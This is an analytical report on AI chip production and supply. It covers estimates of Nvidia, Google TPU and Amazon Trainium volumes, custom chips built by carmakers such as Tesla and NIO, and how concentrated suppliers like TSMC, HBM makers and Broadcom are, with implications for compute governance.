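Nvidia reports its AI chip revenue, but Google pays Broadcom for TPUs and uses most of them itself, so there is no published sales figure for them. Epoch AI maintains the most detailed public estimates, using a different method for each chip designer.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips shipped by dividing Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware by estimated prices for each chip model. It can check the result against figures from Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped, outside China, four million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's estimates are 4.3 million Hopper chips and about 2.5 million Blackwell chips.

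Epoch AI bases its estimate of Google's chip numbers on Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025, of which around 65 per cent, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of this to Google. Converting that revenue into a number of chips is harder because prices differ so much between generations. $12 billion would buy a million TPUv7s at $12,000 each or 2.9 million sixth-generation TPUs at $4,100 each. Epoch AI therefore assigns probabilities to different mixes of generations and runs many simulations.

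Amazon's total comes mostly from its own disclosure. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, using satellite images, company statements and analysts' reports. A month later, Amazon disclosed that the figure was 1.4 million. Epoch AI now says it trusts its Trainium estimates the least. In most of its published ranges, the high end is twice the low end.

Epoch AI adds different chips together by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed in 8-bit operations. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion of these per second and a TPUv7 about 4,600 trillion, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The error over Trainium2 looks smaller by this measure. The missing 1.1 million chips came to about 730,000 H100-equivalents, under 5 per cent of the world total of more than 15 million reported in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales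 Data Explorer*.

Peak speed overstates the useful speed of some chips more than others. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that TPUs sustain about 90 per cent of their peak on the most common type of AI model, against 70 to 80 per cent for GPUs. Blackwell's peak is about 8 per cent higher than TPUv7's, so on those figures the TPU would do slightly more useful work. Chips also differ in memory and software. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually what limits performance.

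Epoch AI estimates, using the same unit, that Google held more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon because of its TPUs. The comparison leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, which they made in far smaller numbers. A company can therefore build up a large share of the world's computing power that doesn't appear in any chip seller's list of customers.

### Why Nvidia looks larger in dollars

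Nvidia's sales revenue includes its profit. Google doesn't sell the TPUs it keeps, so Epoch AI values them at what Google pays its suppliers. The resulting difference in dollars per unit of computing power is large.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Price used in the estimates | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | $37,000 | $14,800 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | $12,000 | $5,200 |
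| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | $4,000 | $6,000 |

These prices somewhat overstate the custom chips' advantage. The table leaves out what Google and Amazon pay their own engineers to design the chips and write the software, and Nvidia's price includes some server parts.

A rough calculation for 2025 gives Google a larger share of its combined total with Nvidia in computing power than in dollars. Nvidia earned $111 billion from AI computing hardware in the nine months to October, while Google's spending on TPUs over nine months would have been about $9 billion, or 7.5 per cent of the combined total. If every dollar bought computing power at the table's prices, Nvidia would have supplied 7.5 million H100-equivalents and Google 1.7 million, making the TPU's share about 19 per cent. Both shares are approximate, since Nvidia also sold older, costlier computing power and Google also bought older TPUs,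 but these details are too small to close the gap.

The same problem distorts Amazon's accounts. Chen (2026) reports in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* that Amazon's in-house chips were bringing in more than $25 billion a year by the summer of 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had said earlier that year that the figure would be about $50 billion if Amazon sold its chips as other chipmakers do, including to its own cloud division. Both figures also include Amazon's other processors, such as Graviton, but the second is twice as large because of how Amazon counts chip revenue.

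Market-share figures therefore need to be labelled with what they measure. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70 per cent in 2026, and quotes a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8 per cent of AI servers shipped that year. In the same forecast, shipments grow by 44.6 per cent for custom chips and 16.1 per cent for merchant GPUs, which implies that the custom share was just under 24 per cent in 2025. Neither the 70 per cent nor the 27.8 per cent is a share of computing power. A government estimating how much computing power comes from other companies' chips should treat Nvidia's share of revenue as an upper limit on its share of computing power.

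### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Forecasters disagree about how fast the custom share will grow, partly because they count different things. Counterpoint Research counts chips, while TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q3 2025* (2026) forecasts the whole market in dollars. *科技巨擘紛紛自研晶片* (2026), from the Taiwanese site TechNews, relays Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of Nvidia's market share. Duprey's *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (2026) reports a projection for Google alone, aimed at investors.

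| Forecast | Published | Counts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | January 2026 | Chips shipped | Custom chips pass 15 million a year in 2028 and overtake GPUs |
| TechInsights | January 2026 | Dollars | Market above $500 billion in 2028 and $800 billion in 2030 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in TechNews | July 2026 | Market share | Nvidia keeps 70 to 75 per cent until 2030 |
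| Duprey | August 2026 | TPUs | 8.8 million by 2027, three times the earlier volume |

Counterpoint's and Bloomberg's forecasts could both come true. In the previous table, a GPU sells for $37,000 and a TPU for $12,000. If companies install equal numbers of custom chips and Nvidia GPUs in 2028 at those prices, Nvidia would still take 75 per cent of the money but supply only about half of the new computing power.

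Estimates differ on when custom chips will overtake GPUs. Counterpoint expects it in 2028, but if the growth rates forecast for 2026 continued, custom chips would make up only 37 per cent of shipments that year and would not overtake GPUs until 2031. Shipments of custom chips grow in jumps, as one large buyer brings a new generation into production, so assuming steady growth could put the date too early or too late.

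More recent projections for Google are higher. Counterpoint expected the TPU's share of custom chips to fall from 64 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2027 as Meta and Microsoft expanded. If 8.8 million TPUs were 52 per cent of the total, there would be about 17 million custom chips in 2027, more than Counterpoint expected for 2028. Either expectations for Google rose sharply between January and August, or the two forecasts count chips differently. In January, TechInsights also raised its forecast for custom chips, citing larger plans at Google and Amazon.

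Dollar forecasts will also rise as Google sells more TPUs to outsiders at market prices. Parekh cites one analyst's estimate of $138 billion in TPU sales in 2028. That would be more than a quarter of a $500 billion market, leaving almost nothing for AMD, Amazon and others if Nvidia keeps 70 per cent or more. At least one of these three numbers is probably wrong, most likely the $500 billion market size, which looks too low because TechInsights had already brought that forecast forward by a year.

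All of these forecasts depend on the programmes arriving on time. Microsoft's several gigawatts, Meta's Arke and Astrid, and most of OpenAI's 10 gigawatts should come in 2027 or later. Given the delays to Maia 200 and MediaTek's TPU, a slip of six months to a year in any one of these programmes would not be surprising.

### When an in-house chip goes on sale

Google and Amazon are starting to sell some of their in-house chips. Until recently, outsiders could only rent time on TPUs in data centres that Google controlled. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reported that Google began selling them in July 2026 for use in customers' own buildings, though it still kept most of its supply. Meta is one such customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

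By October, Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers, according to Thomas Kurian, the head of its cloud division. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*, reports that they include AI developers, banks and trading firms, and that Google sells the chips as complete systems with networking and software. Oracle will buy TPUs and rent them out from 2027, the first large cloud company other than Google to do so. OpenAI also plans to buy them. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) quotes Kurian's claim that Google's TPU sales business is twice the size of the nearest rival cloud company's.

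Much of the demand comes from Anthropic. Parekh adds up the commitments in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. They include $161.2 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom, $114.5 billion with Google Cloud, some of it for other services, and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion more between 2028 and 2031. The total, roughly $400 billion, is about half of Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power. Anthropic is also the largest user of Trainium, so a change in its plans would affect both of the big custom chip programmes.

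Amazon is more than a year behind Google in selling its chips for use outside its own data centres. Jassy said in the summer of 2026 that there was a "real chance" of selling Trainium this way, and confirmed the plan on the next earnings call. TechSpot reports that Amazon will start delivering ready-to-use systems in late 2027, and that its engineers are testing the chips in buildings Amazon did not design and with other companies' networking equipment. SemiAnalysis puts a Trainium3 at $20,000 to $25,000 and a comparable Nvidia chip at about $53,000. Xie and colleagues note that Amazon had already separated its chip unit from its cloud division in December 2025 and given it its own profit-and-loss account. Peter DeSantis, who runs the unit, expects the main difficulty to be getting enough supply from TSMC.

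Google's TPU is already partly a merchant accelerator, meaning a chip offered to any buyer, and Amazon's Trainium will be from late 2027. Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA remain custom chips, built for the companies' own products. Unlike Nvidia, Google is the largest user of its own chips, so in a shortage at TSMC it could supply Gemini before delivering the chips it owes OpenAI and Anthropic. So far, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all keep other suppliers.

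Google's sales of TPUs to outside customers also create records like those from Nvidia's sales, but most TPUs still stay at Google.

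## What have carmakers achieved with their own chips?

A carmaker that wants its cars to drive themselves needs accelerators in a data centre to train the driving model on video from its cars. It also needs a chip in each car to run the model, which turns what the cameras see into steering and braking many times a second. The in-car chip has to draw little power, work for years in heat and cold, and be cheap enough to go into every vehicle. Several carmakers now make good in-car chips. Carmakers have had much less success with training chips, and Tesla, the best-known to try one, abandoned its first design in 2025.

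### Tesla's in-car chips

Tesla used Nvidia's chips for driving until April 2019, when it introduced its own, now known as AI3. The chip performs 72 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Tesla has not published a figure for the chip's successor, AI4, which Samsung makes on a 7-nanometre-class process. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said AI4 is three to eight times as powerful as AI3, and 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026) uses that range to estimate 216 to 576 TOPS.

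Memory has limited these chips more than arithmetic has. *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD* (刘, 2026) reports that Musk told Tesla investors in April 2026 that AI3 has only an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth, too little to run the driving software without human supervision. He also announced AI4.5, an upgrade to AI4 that would double its memory from 16 to 32 gigabytes and go into production in mid-2027. On 22 November he cut AI4.5's memory to 24 gigabytes because prices had risen so much. He cancelled the chip less than two weeks later, according to two people who spoke to The Information for *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*. IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026) gives insufficient memory bandwidth as the main reason.

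The cancellation leaves Tesla's cars without a confirmed successor to AI4. Musk says AI4 can already drive better than a human and that Tesla's cars will keep using it. IT之家 reports that Tesla is nevertheless studying how to adapt its next two chips, AI5 and AI6, for cars. It designed both mainly for its Optimus humanoid robot and for data centres.

Tesla has sent the AI5 design to two foundries. TSMC will make it on a 3-nanometre process and Samsung on a 2-nanometre process in Taylor, Texas. The versions differ slightly because each foundry turns a design into circuits in its own way (IT之家, *称三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片，将采用2nm工艺在得州工厂量产*, 2026). Samsung's version was ready for manufacture in July 2026, months after TSMC's (Shilov, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, 2026). Tesla expects volume production in 2027. It also has a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung that runs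 to 2033. Samsung disclosed the contract in July 2025, and Musk said it would cover AI6.

Using two foundries protects Tesla more than most designers of custom chips, but it must still wait for advanced manufacturing capacity. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Taiwanese newspaper report that Global Unichip, a design-services firm affiliated with TSMC, has won the AI5 project. Global Unichip will probably give its limited 3-nanometre capacity to cloud customers such as Google first, which could delay large-scale use of AI5 in cars until 2028. The report is second-hand, but it is plausible that cloud companies would come first, since they place larger orders and can pay more per chip. Tesla and SpaceX plan to build their own factory, Terafab, though Musk has admitted that it may miss its 2028 target.

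### Dojo

Tesla presented Dojo in 2021 as a supercomputer for training driving models on video from its cars. It designed the D1 processor itself, partly to depend less on Nvidia. D1 kept its working data mainly in SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor, and Tesla packed 25 of the chips onto each training tile so that data could move quickly between them. In 2023 Musk expected to spend more than $1 billion on Dojo by the end of 2024.

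Meanwhile, Tesla kept buying Nvidia's chips. By mid-2025 its main training cluster, in Texas, had grown to 67,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware. When Tesla disbanded the Dojo team that August, Musk said it made no sense to divide the company's effort between two very different chip designs. He said AI5 and AI6 would be excellent for running models and at least fairly good for training them.

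Tesla revived the project within months. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* describes the plans the company showed in November 2026. The third Dojo chip, which Tesla intends for use in space, will replace the SRAM-centred design with several dies and stacked HBM, as Nvidia, Google and Amazon already do in their accelerators. The change makes a competitive training chip more likely, but Tesla will have to buy HBM from the same three companies as everyone else.

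### Chinese carmakers

Liu (2026) reports in *Smart-driving chips* that Chinese carmakers want to rely less on Nvidia and on Horizon Robotics, a Chinese supplier of driving chips. NIO, XPeng and Li Auto have put their own chips in production cars. BYD, the largest Chinese maker of electric cars, has presented one.

NIO began its chip project in 2021 with a team that grew to more than 600 engineers. The resulting chip, the NX9031, is made on a 5-nanometre process and runs at 1,000 TOPS, which Internet Info Agency (2026) equates to four of Nvidia's older Orin-X chips. 虎嗅网's *比亚迪发布自研4纳米智驾芯片璇玑A3，算力700TOPS* (2026) puts the saving at about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400) per car. At that rate, a half-billion-dollar design pays for itself after some 350,000 cars, far fewer than a carmaker saving $200 a chip would need. NIO is close to that number. 郑's *蔚来芯片子公司神玑首次独立参展WAIC，瞄准汽车之外AI市场* (2026) reports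 that it had shipped more than 300,000 of the chips by July 2026.

XPeng has gone furthest in replacing Nvidia. Its president, Brian Gu, says that all its current cars use its Turing chip and that Volkswagen uses Turing in vehicles for the Chinese market. TechNode's *Xpeng plans to sell Turing chips to rival automakers and robotics companies* (2026) reports that XPeng now wants more outside customers. Ian's *NIO begins external licensing of its 5m NX9031 chip to another chipmaker* reports that NIO has also licensed the NX9031's technology to another chipmaker and put its chip business into a separate company, Shenji, which has raised nearly 3 billion yuan from investors. Outside sales and licensing let carmakers spread the design cost over more chips. But a rival carmaker may hesitate to depend on a competitor for the chip that drives its cars, a difficulty Rey and Tirole described for AT&T.

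Li Auto's M100, another 5-nanometre chip, has the highest peak speed of the Chinese in-car chips in production, at 1,280 TOPS. BYD's Xuanji A3 uses a newer 4-nanometre process but reaches only about 700 TOPS, so BYD combines three of them in a car.

BYD said at the A3's launch in May 2026 that volume production had begun. *BYD's 4nm smart-driving chip signals deeper EV supply-chain integration* (Yu, 2026) reports that the first production car to use the chip, from BYD's Denza brand, will come in 2027. Both statements could be true, because a foundry can start making a chip long before a carmaker finishes testing it for safety. Yuan Chengyin, who heads a Chinese alliance for car-chip development, gave the A3 six out of ten in an interview with the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, which 虎嗅网 republished, because BYD had built the chip and checked its specifications but had yet to prove it in cars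 on a large scale. Until Denza's cars are on sale, the A3 belongs with the announced chips.

BYD is also the best test of whether a carmaker can do without an outside foundry. It bought a loss-making chip factory in Ningbo in 2008, rebuilt it, and became one of the world's larger makers of the power chips that control electric motors. Power chips can be made well on old manufacturing processes, but a 4-nanometre processor needs a newer one, so BYD has to buy it from outside. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks With Chinese Carmakers Like BYD* points to Samsung as a likely supplier. Huang (2026), in *China’s in-house auto chip push could reshape costs, supply chains*, finds that Chinese carmakers generally depend on outside foundries too.

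NIO's choice of foundry was just as narrow. When it was preparing the NX9031 for production, only TSMC and Samsung could make 5-nanometre chips, according to KrASIA's *Nio and Xpeng’s in-house chips enter tapeout phase, paving way for deployment*. An industry insider told KrASIA that Samsung charged 30 per cent less than TSMC and had more spare capacity. Evertiq noted that NIO could order from either because the United States had not blacklisted it. A Chinese carmaker that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own therefore depends directly on a Taiwanese or South Korean foundry instead of an American designer, and the United States also screens those foundries' Chinese customers.

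### How many cars make a data centre?

At about 2,000 TOPS each, 100,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of 200 million TOPS. Matching that would take 200,000 of NIO's chips, which reach 1,000 TOPS each. Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, reaches 17,500 TOPS, so matching 100,000 of those would take 1.75 million NIO chips.

| In-car chip | Peak speed (TOPS) | Chips to match 100,000 H100s | Chips to match 100,000 Rubins |
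|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla AI3 | 72 | 2.8 million | 24 million |
| Tesla AI4 | 216 to 576 (estimate) | 350,000 to 930,000 | 3 to 8 million |
| BYD Xuanji A3 | 700 | 290,000 | 2.5 million |
| NIO NX9031 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1.75 million |
| Li Auto M100 | 1,280 | 160,000 | 1.4 million |

On paper, NIO's 300,000 chips are equivalent to about 150,000 H100s, or 1 per cent of the world total that Epoch AI estimated. That would have been enough to pass the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, but the order counted only chips linked together in one data centre.

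That condition matters a lot, because peak speed measures only arithmetic. An H100 reads its memory at about 3,350 gigabytes per second and an NX9031 at 546, so matching the cluster's memory speed would take about 610,000 NIO chips instead of 200,000. Carmakers also usually quote speeds for whole-number arithmetic, but training mostly needs numbers with fractional parts, which in-car chips may handle more slowly.

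Model size is a bigger obstacle. A model with a trillion weights, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per weight. Tesla's AI4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 63 chips just to hold the weights, and training needs several times more room for intermediate results. Data centres split the model across many accelerators, joined by links so fast that they work almost as if they shared one memory. Each accelerator passes partial results to the next many times in every training step. Chips in 63 different cars would have to do this over the mobile network, and most would spend nearly all their time waiting.

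Even if a car could hold the whole model, the chips would still have to combine the results from their separate shares of the data after every training step. Sending one byte per weight over a 100-megabit mobile connection would take 80,000 seconds, or 22 hours, compared with 20 seconds over a 400-gigabit link in a data centre. Sending data from the cars would therefore take about 250 years over a run of 100,000 steps.

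Engineers can shorten this a lot by compressing the data and having chips combine results less often. A thousandfold reduction would bring 250 years down to three months. Developers who spread one training run over several data centres use similar methods, so slow links alone may not always prevent training on scattered chips. However, a car cannot hold the whole model, as each of those data centres can.

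### When the chips leave the car

Unlike training, running a model requires no fast link between chips if the model fits on one. In October 2025 Musk suggested that Tesla's parked cars could one day run models for customers, and imagined 100 million cars with about a kilowatt of computing power each. AI4's 16 gigabytes of memory would limit this use too, restricting the cars to fairly small models.

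Carmakers' plans for robots and data centres are a better reason to think their chips could matter. On 22 November 2026 Musk named Optimus robots and Tesla's training clusters as the first places AI5 would go, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw*. If AI5 has ten times AI4's raw speed, as he says, it will reach 2,160 to 5,760 TOPS, or one to three H100-equivalents. Tesla's claim of a fortyfold gain includes a factor of five for better use of the silicon, which does not count as peak speed. A hundred thousand of these chips in one building, with good links between them, would be a serious training cluster.

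Musk has also said that AI5 could deliver two to three times the performance per watt of Nvidia's products at about a tenth of the cost (Lee, 2026, *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips*). He was talking about cars and robots, where Tesla can strip out everything its own software does not need. The claim is weak evidence about training, where Dojo is a reason to be careful with Tesla's forecasts. 快科技 estimates AI6's speed at 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS, but the chip is not due until 2029 or 2030, and Nvidia is already shipping Rubin, which reaches 17,500 TOPS.

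Chinese carmakers are also using their own, smaller chips beyond cars. XPeng already uses its Turing chip in its IRON robot and opened a robot production line in September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *XPeng's Turing chip expands beyond cars* (2026). NIO's Shenji offers one version of its chip for robots and another for running AI agents.

At least four carmakers, three of them Chinese, now design advanced AI chips, and BYD is likely to follow. All of them are new customers for TSMC or Samsung, but they have added little computing power that could train a frontier model. If Tesla changes that with AI5, it will be one more American company with a custom accelerator, and it will depend on foundries and memory makers as much as Google does.

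A Chinese carmaker that put its chips into servers would be harder to deal with. Sastry and colleagues wanted to limit compute governance to data-centre AI chips, which works as long as the chips in cars and robots are clearly different. A foundry that makes 300,000 driving chips for a Chinese customer sees the design and the size of the order, but it can't see how many of the chips end up in cars.

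## Which suppliers do all these chips share?

A company that designs its own accelerator buys fewer chips from Nvidia and starts buying from Nvidia's suppliers. Google's TPU and Nvidia's GPUs need the same design software, advanced wafers, HBM and packaging. Nvidia does its own layout, so the only input it doesn't also buy is the work of a design-services firm such as Broadcom.

### How narrow each step is

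Akimitsu measures market concentration at most of these steps with the HHI, using 2025 market shares from market analysts. The last column of the table converts each index into the equivalent number of equal-sized firms.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Three largest firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | Three largest firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
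| HBM | Largest firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu squares the shares of named suppliers only, so each figure is a minimum. Leaving out the others makes little difference here. If a single firm held the 10 per cent of packaging that TSMC does not, the index for packaging would rise to 8,200. The index for design software could reach about 2,400 at most.

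The quality of the data varies more. Akimitsu grades every number by its origin, from official counts down to proxies. The cloud figure is a proxy that uses cloud revenue in place of installed computing power, so it leaves out the compute that Google or Meta keeps for its own products. The figures for memory and packaging come from market trackers and shift from quarter to quarter. ASML's 10,000 follows directly from its being the only maker of EUV machines.

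The scores also depend on how each market is defined. CoWoS is TSMC's own process, so TSMC will always be near the top of a market defined as CoWoS, and a broader definition of advanced packaging would produce a lower score. Akimitsu defends the narrow definition, arguing that a market should end where buyers run out of substitutes. Chipmaking equipment is a good argument for that view. Five firms sell 70 per cent of it, which looks like ordinary competition among large companies, but one of the machines has a single maker.

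Akimitsu reports that 92 per cent of advanced manufacturing takes place in Taiwan but gives no HHI for it. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 85 to 95 per cent of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below, which implies an HHI between about 7,200 and 9,000. Custom accelerators depend on TSMC even more heavily. Counterpoint Research estimates that it makes close to 99 per cent of the wafers for the ten largest buyers' own chips, which implies an HHI of about 9,800. Tesla's orders from Samsung are an exception, but so far a small one.

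Governments can regulate companies that operate in their countries, and the HBM market is more concentrated by country than by company. If SK Hynix, the largest maker, has 57 per cent of the market and the index is 4,174, the other two makers must have about 22 and 21 per cent. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so South Korea has nearly 80 per cent of the market and the index by country is about 6,600. Akimitsu found the same pattern among developers of leading AI models, whose index in 2025 was about 490 by company and above 5,000 by country.

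### From one chip designer to four

Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators. That share alone gives an HHI of about 7,400. Suppose custom chips succeed and four designers end up with 40, 30, 15 and 15 per cent:

40² + 30² + 15² + 15² = 2,950

The chip design market would go from the equivalent of 1.4 equal-sized firms to 3.4. US antitrust agencies would still call it highly concentrated, but a government that wanted something from chip designers would have to persuade four of them. If all four kept sending their chips to TSMC for packaging, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for packaging would stay at 8,100.

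The 86 per cent figure probably overstates Nvidia's lead, because shares of sales undercount the chips that Google keeps. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia's accelerators used about 377,000 wafers of CoWoS packaging, Google's 81,000 and AMD's 55,000, which leaves roughly 47,000 for Amazon. By this physical measure, Nvidia had 67 per cent of the four designers' total, and the index for the four was about 4,900.

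By that measure, chip design is already more than halfway to the four-designer case, but it got no closer in 2025. Google's use of packaging grew by more than 50 per cent that year, but Nvidia's doubled, and Nvidia's share of all CoWoS capacity rose from 53 to 59 per cent.

TSMC might also gain power if chip designers were closer in size. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a high market share gives a seller less power when the buyer is also powerful. Nvidia takes well over half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, and TSMC would struggle to replace it quickly. Four designers of similar size would each have less bargaining power than Nvidia has now. Custom accelerators would then weaken the chokepoint in chip design but strengthen the one in packaging.

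### Who uses the memory, packaging and wafers

Epoch AI estimates what share of the world supply of each common input the four largest American designers use. It multiplies the number of chips each company made by the memory, packaging and silicon in each chip, adds an allowance for parts that fail, and divides by an estimate of that supply. It infers TSMC's wafer output from its revenue, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mainly from what SK Hynix and Micron disclose.

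| Input, 2025 | Nvidia | Google, AMD and Amazon | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | 69% | 21% | 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 59% | 28% | 87% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 7% | 3% | 10% |

HBM became scarce very quickly. The four designers used about two-thirds of it throughout 2024, 92 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 97 per cent in the fourth. Their share rose partly because each chip needed more memory (Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes and its B300 has 288) and partly because American export controls cut Chinese purchases from December 2024. The 97 per cent figure is the least certain, because Epoch AI had to guess when Nvidia bought the memory it was holding at the end of the year. The annual shares are more reliable. TrendForce, a market research firm, puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68 per cent, one percentage point below Epoch AI's estimate.

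Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. It also cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines, which ASML makes. ASML therefore supplies both the foundry that makes an accelerator's logic dies and at least one of the companies that make its memory.

Most logic wafers, unlike most HBM, go into phones, computers and networking equipment. Epoch AI estimates the four designers' share at 10 to 12 per cent, depending on the method. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined. An AI company that needs more logic wafers can outbid a phone maker, but one that needs more HBM has to take it from another AI company or wait for a new factory. Competition for wafers will increase as Nvidia moves to the 3-nanometre process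 with Rubin.

This difference also affects how easily a government can find AI chips in the supply chain. At the foundry, roughly nine in ten advanced wafers go to something other than these companies' accelerators, so an inspector has to pick out the AI orders from many others. HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely into AI hardware, so counting memory stacks or finished packages would catch both Google's and Nvidia's chips, with far fewer unrelated products to sort through.

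### Why Epoch AI has two figures for packaging

One Epoch AI analysis estimates that the four designers used over 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity in 2025, while Epoch AI's Components Explorer puts their share at roughly 80 to 85 per cent. The two estimates cover different months and are calculated from different capacity totals.

The lower range covers the period after TSMC expanded. The four designers used 99 per cent of capacity in the first quarter of 2025, then 83, 86 and 84 per cent in the next three quarters. The same model gives 87 per cent for the whole year.

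The higher figure compares the chips made for 2025 with the capacity available about eight weeks earlier, when TSMC would have been packaging them. Its year runs from November 2024 to November 2025, so it includes two months at the end of 2024, when capacity was small, and leaves out the end of 2025, when it was largest. Because monthly capacity rose from about 39,000 wafers to 66,000 during 2025, this shift cuts the year's capacity from about 640,000 wafers to between 580,000 and 625,000. The four designers' 560,000 or so wafers are 87 per cent of the calendar-year capacity and 90 to 97 per cent of the shifted capacity.

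The two analyses also treat unsold stock differently, but the change in capacity is enough to explain the gap. TSMC did not necessarily have the remaining 10 or 15 per cent of its capacity to spare. Some of it went to designers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Microsoft and Meta, and some may have been idle while new lines started up.

### Small costs and large losses

Under Akimitsu's cost-share formula, a rise in an input's price passes through to the product in proportion to the input's share of the product's cost. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, memory made up 63 per cent of what the four designers spent on accelerator components, packaging 15 per cent and logic dies 13 per cent. These estimates are rough, and the widest range for memory is 54 to 73 per cent.

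The formula is generally exact only for small price changes, but it also works for large ones here because a finished design needs a fixed amount of each input. If TSMC doubled the price of packaging, the designers' component bill would rise by 15 per cent. Packaging a B200 costs about $1,100, and the chip sells for around $32,000, so the customer's price would rise by only 3 per cent if Nvidia passed on exactly the extra cost. Doubling the price of HBM would add 9 per cent.

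Google is more exposed to memory prices than a B200 buyer. Its TPUs used about 8 per cent of the $35 billion of HBM sold in 2025, or $2.8 billion, which is nearly a quarter of the roughly $12 billion Google paid Broadcom for chips. Newer Nvidia chips carry more memory than the B200, which narrows the gap, but memory is a larger share of a company's chip bill when it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin.

Losing an input does more damage than a moderate increase in its price. Without $1,100 worth of packaging, Nvidia cannot finish a chip that it could sell for $32,000, a loss of 29 times the price of the missing step. Gallium, Akimitsu's main example, is an even more extreme case. China put the metal under export licensing in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price elsewhere rose sharply.

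Small markets also tend to stay concentrated because there is little money in entering them. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to produce gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. Each decision made sense for the producer, but together they left China in control of gallium production.

Packaging failures also discourage customers from switching suppliers, because each one ruins the logic die and the memory already attached to it. For a B200, those parts cost roughly $3,900. If TSMC succeeded 95 times in 100 and a cheaper rival 85 times, the rival's customer would lose about $480 more in ruined parts for every working chip. The rival would have to charge over 40 per cent less than TSMC to match its overall cost. A new packaging plant starts with a poor success rate and improves with practice, which makes the first customers hard to find.

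### Is Broadcom a new chokepoint?

Custom accelerators add one stage to the supply chain, design services, which at first sight looks as concentrated as the others. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that Broadcom and Marvell together had about 95 per cent of the co-design work on custom AI chips. Broadcom is much the larger of the two. *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects to ship Google "tens of billions of dollars worth of processors" every year for several years.

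Broadcom (2026) earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in the quarter that ended in early August, more than three times as much as a year before. If networking chips made up about 40 per cent of that, as Broadcom had forecast for the previous quarter, custom accelerators brought in around $10 billion.

Long contracts tie Google, the largest customer, to Broadcom. In April 2026 Broadcom announced one agreement to develop and supply future generations of Google's TPUs and another to supply networking and other parts for Google's server racks. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) says the arrangement runs through 2031, though Broadcom's filing ties that date more clearly to the rack parts than to the chips. From 2027 Anthropic will also get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom.

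Google can still use design partners other than Broadcom, and it has been adding them. Broadcom acknowledged on an earnings call that it would not win every TPU order, according to DIGITIMES's *Google TPU訂單大搬風 聯發科、Marvell、博通三分天下* (2026). *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reports that the tenth-generation TPU will have several design partners.

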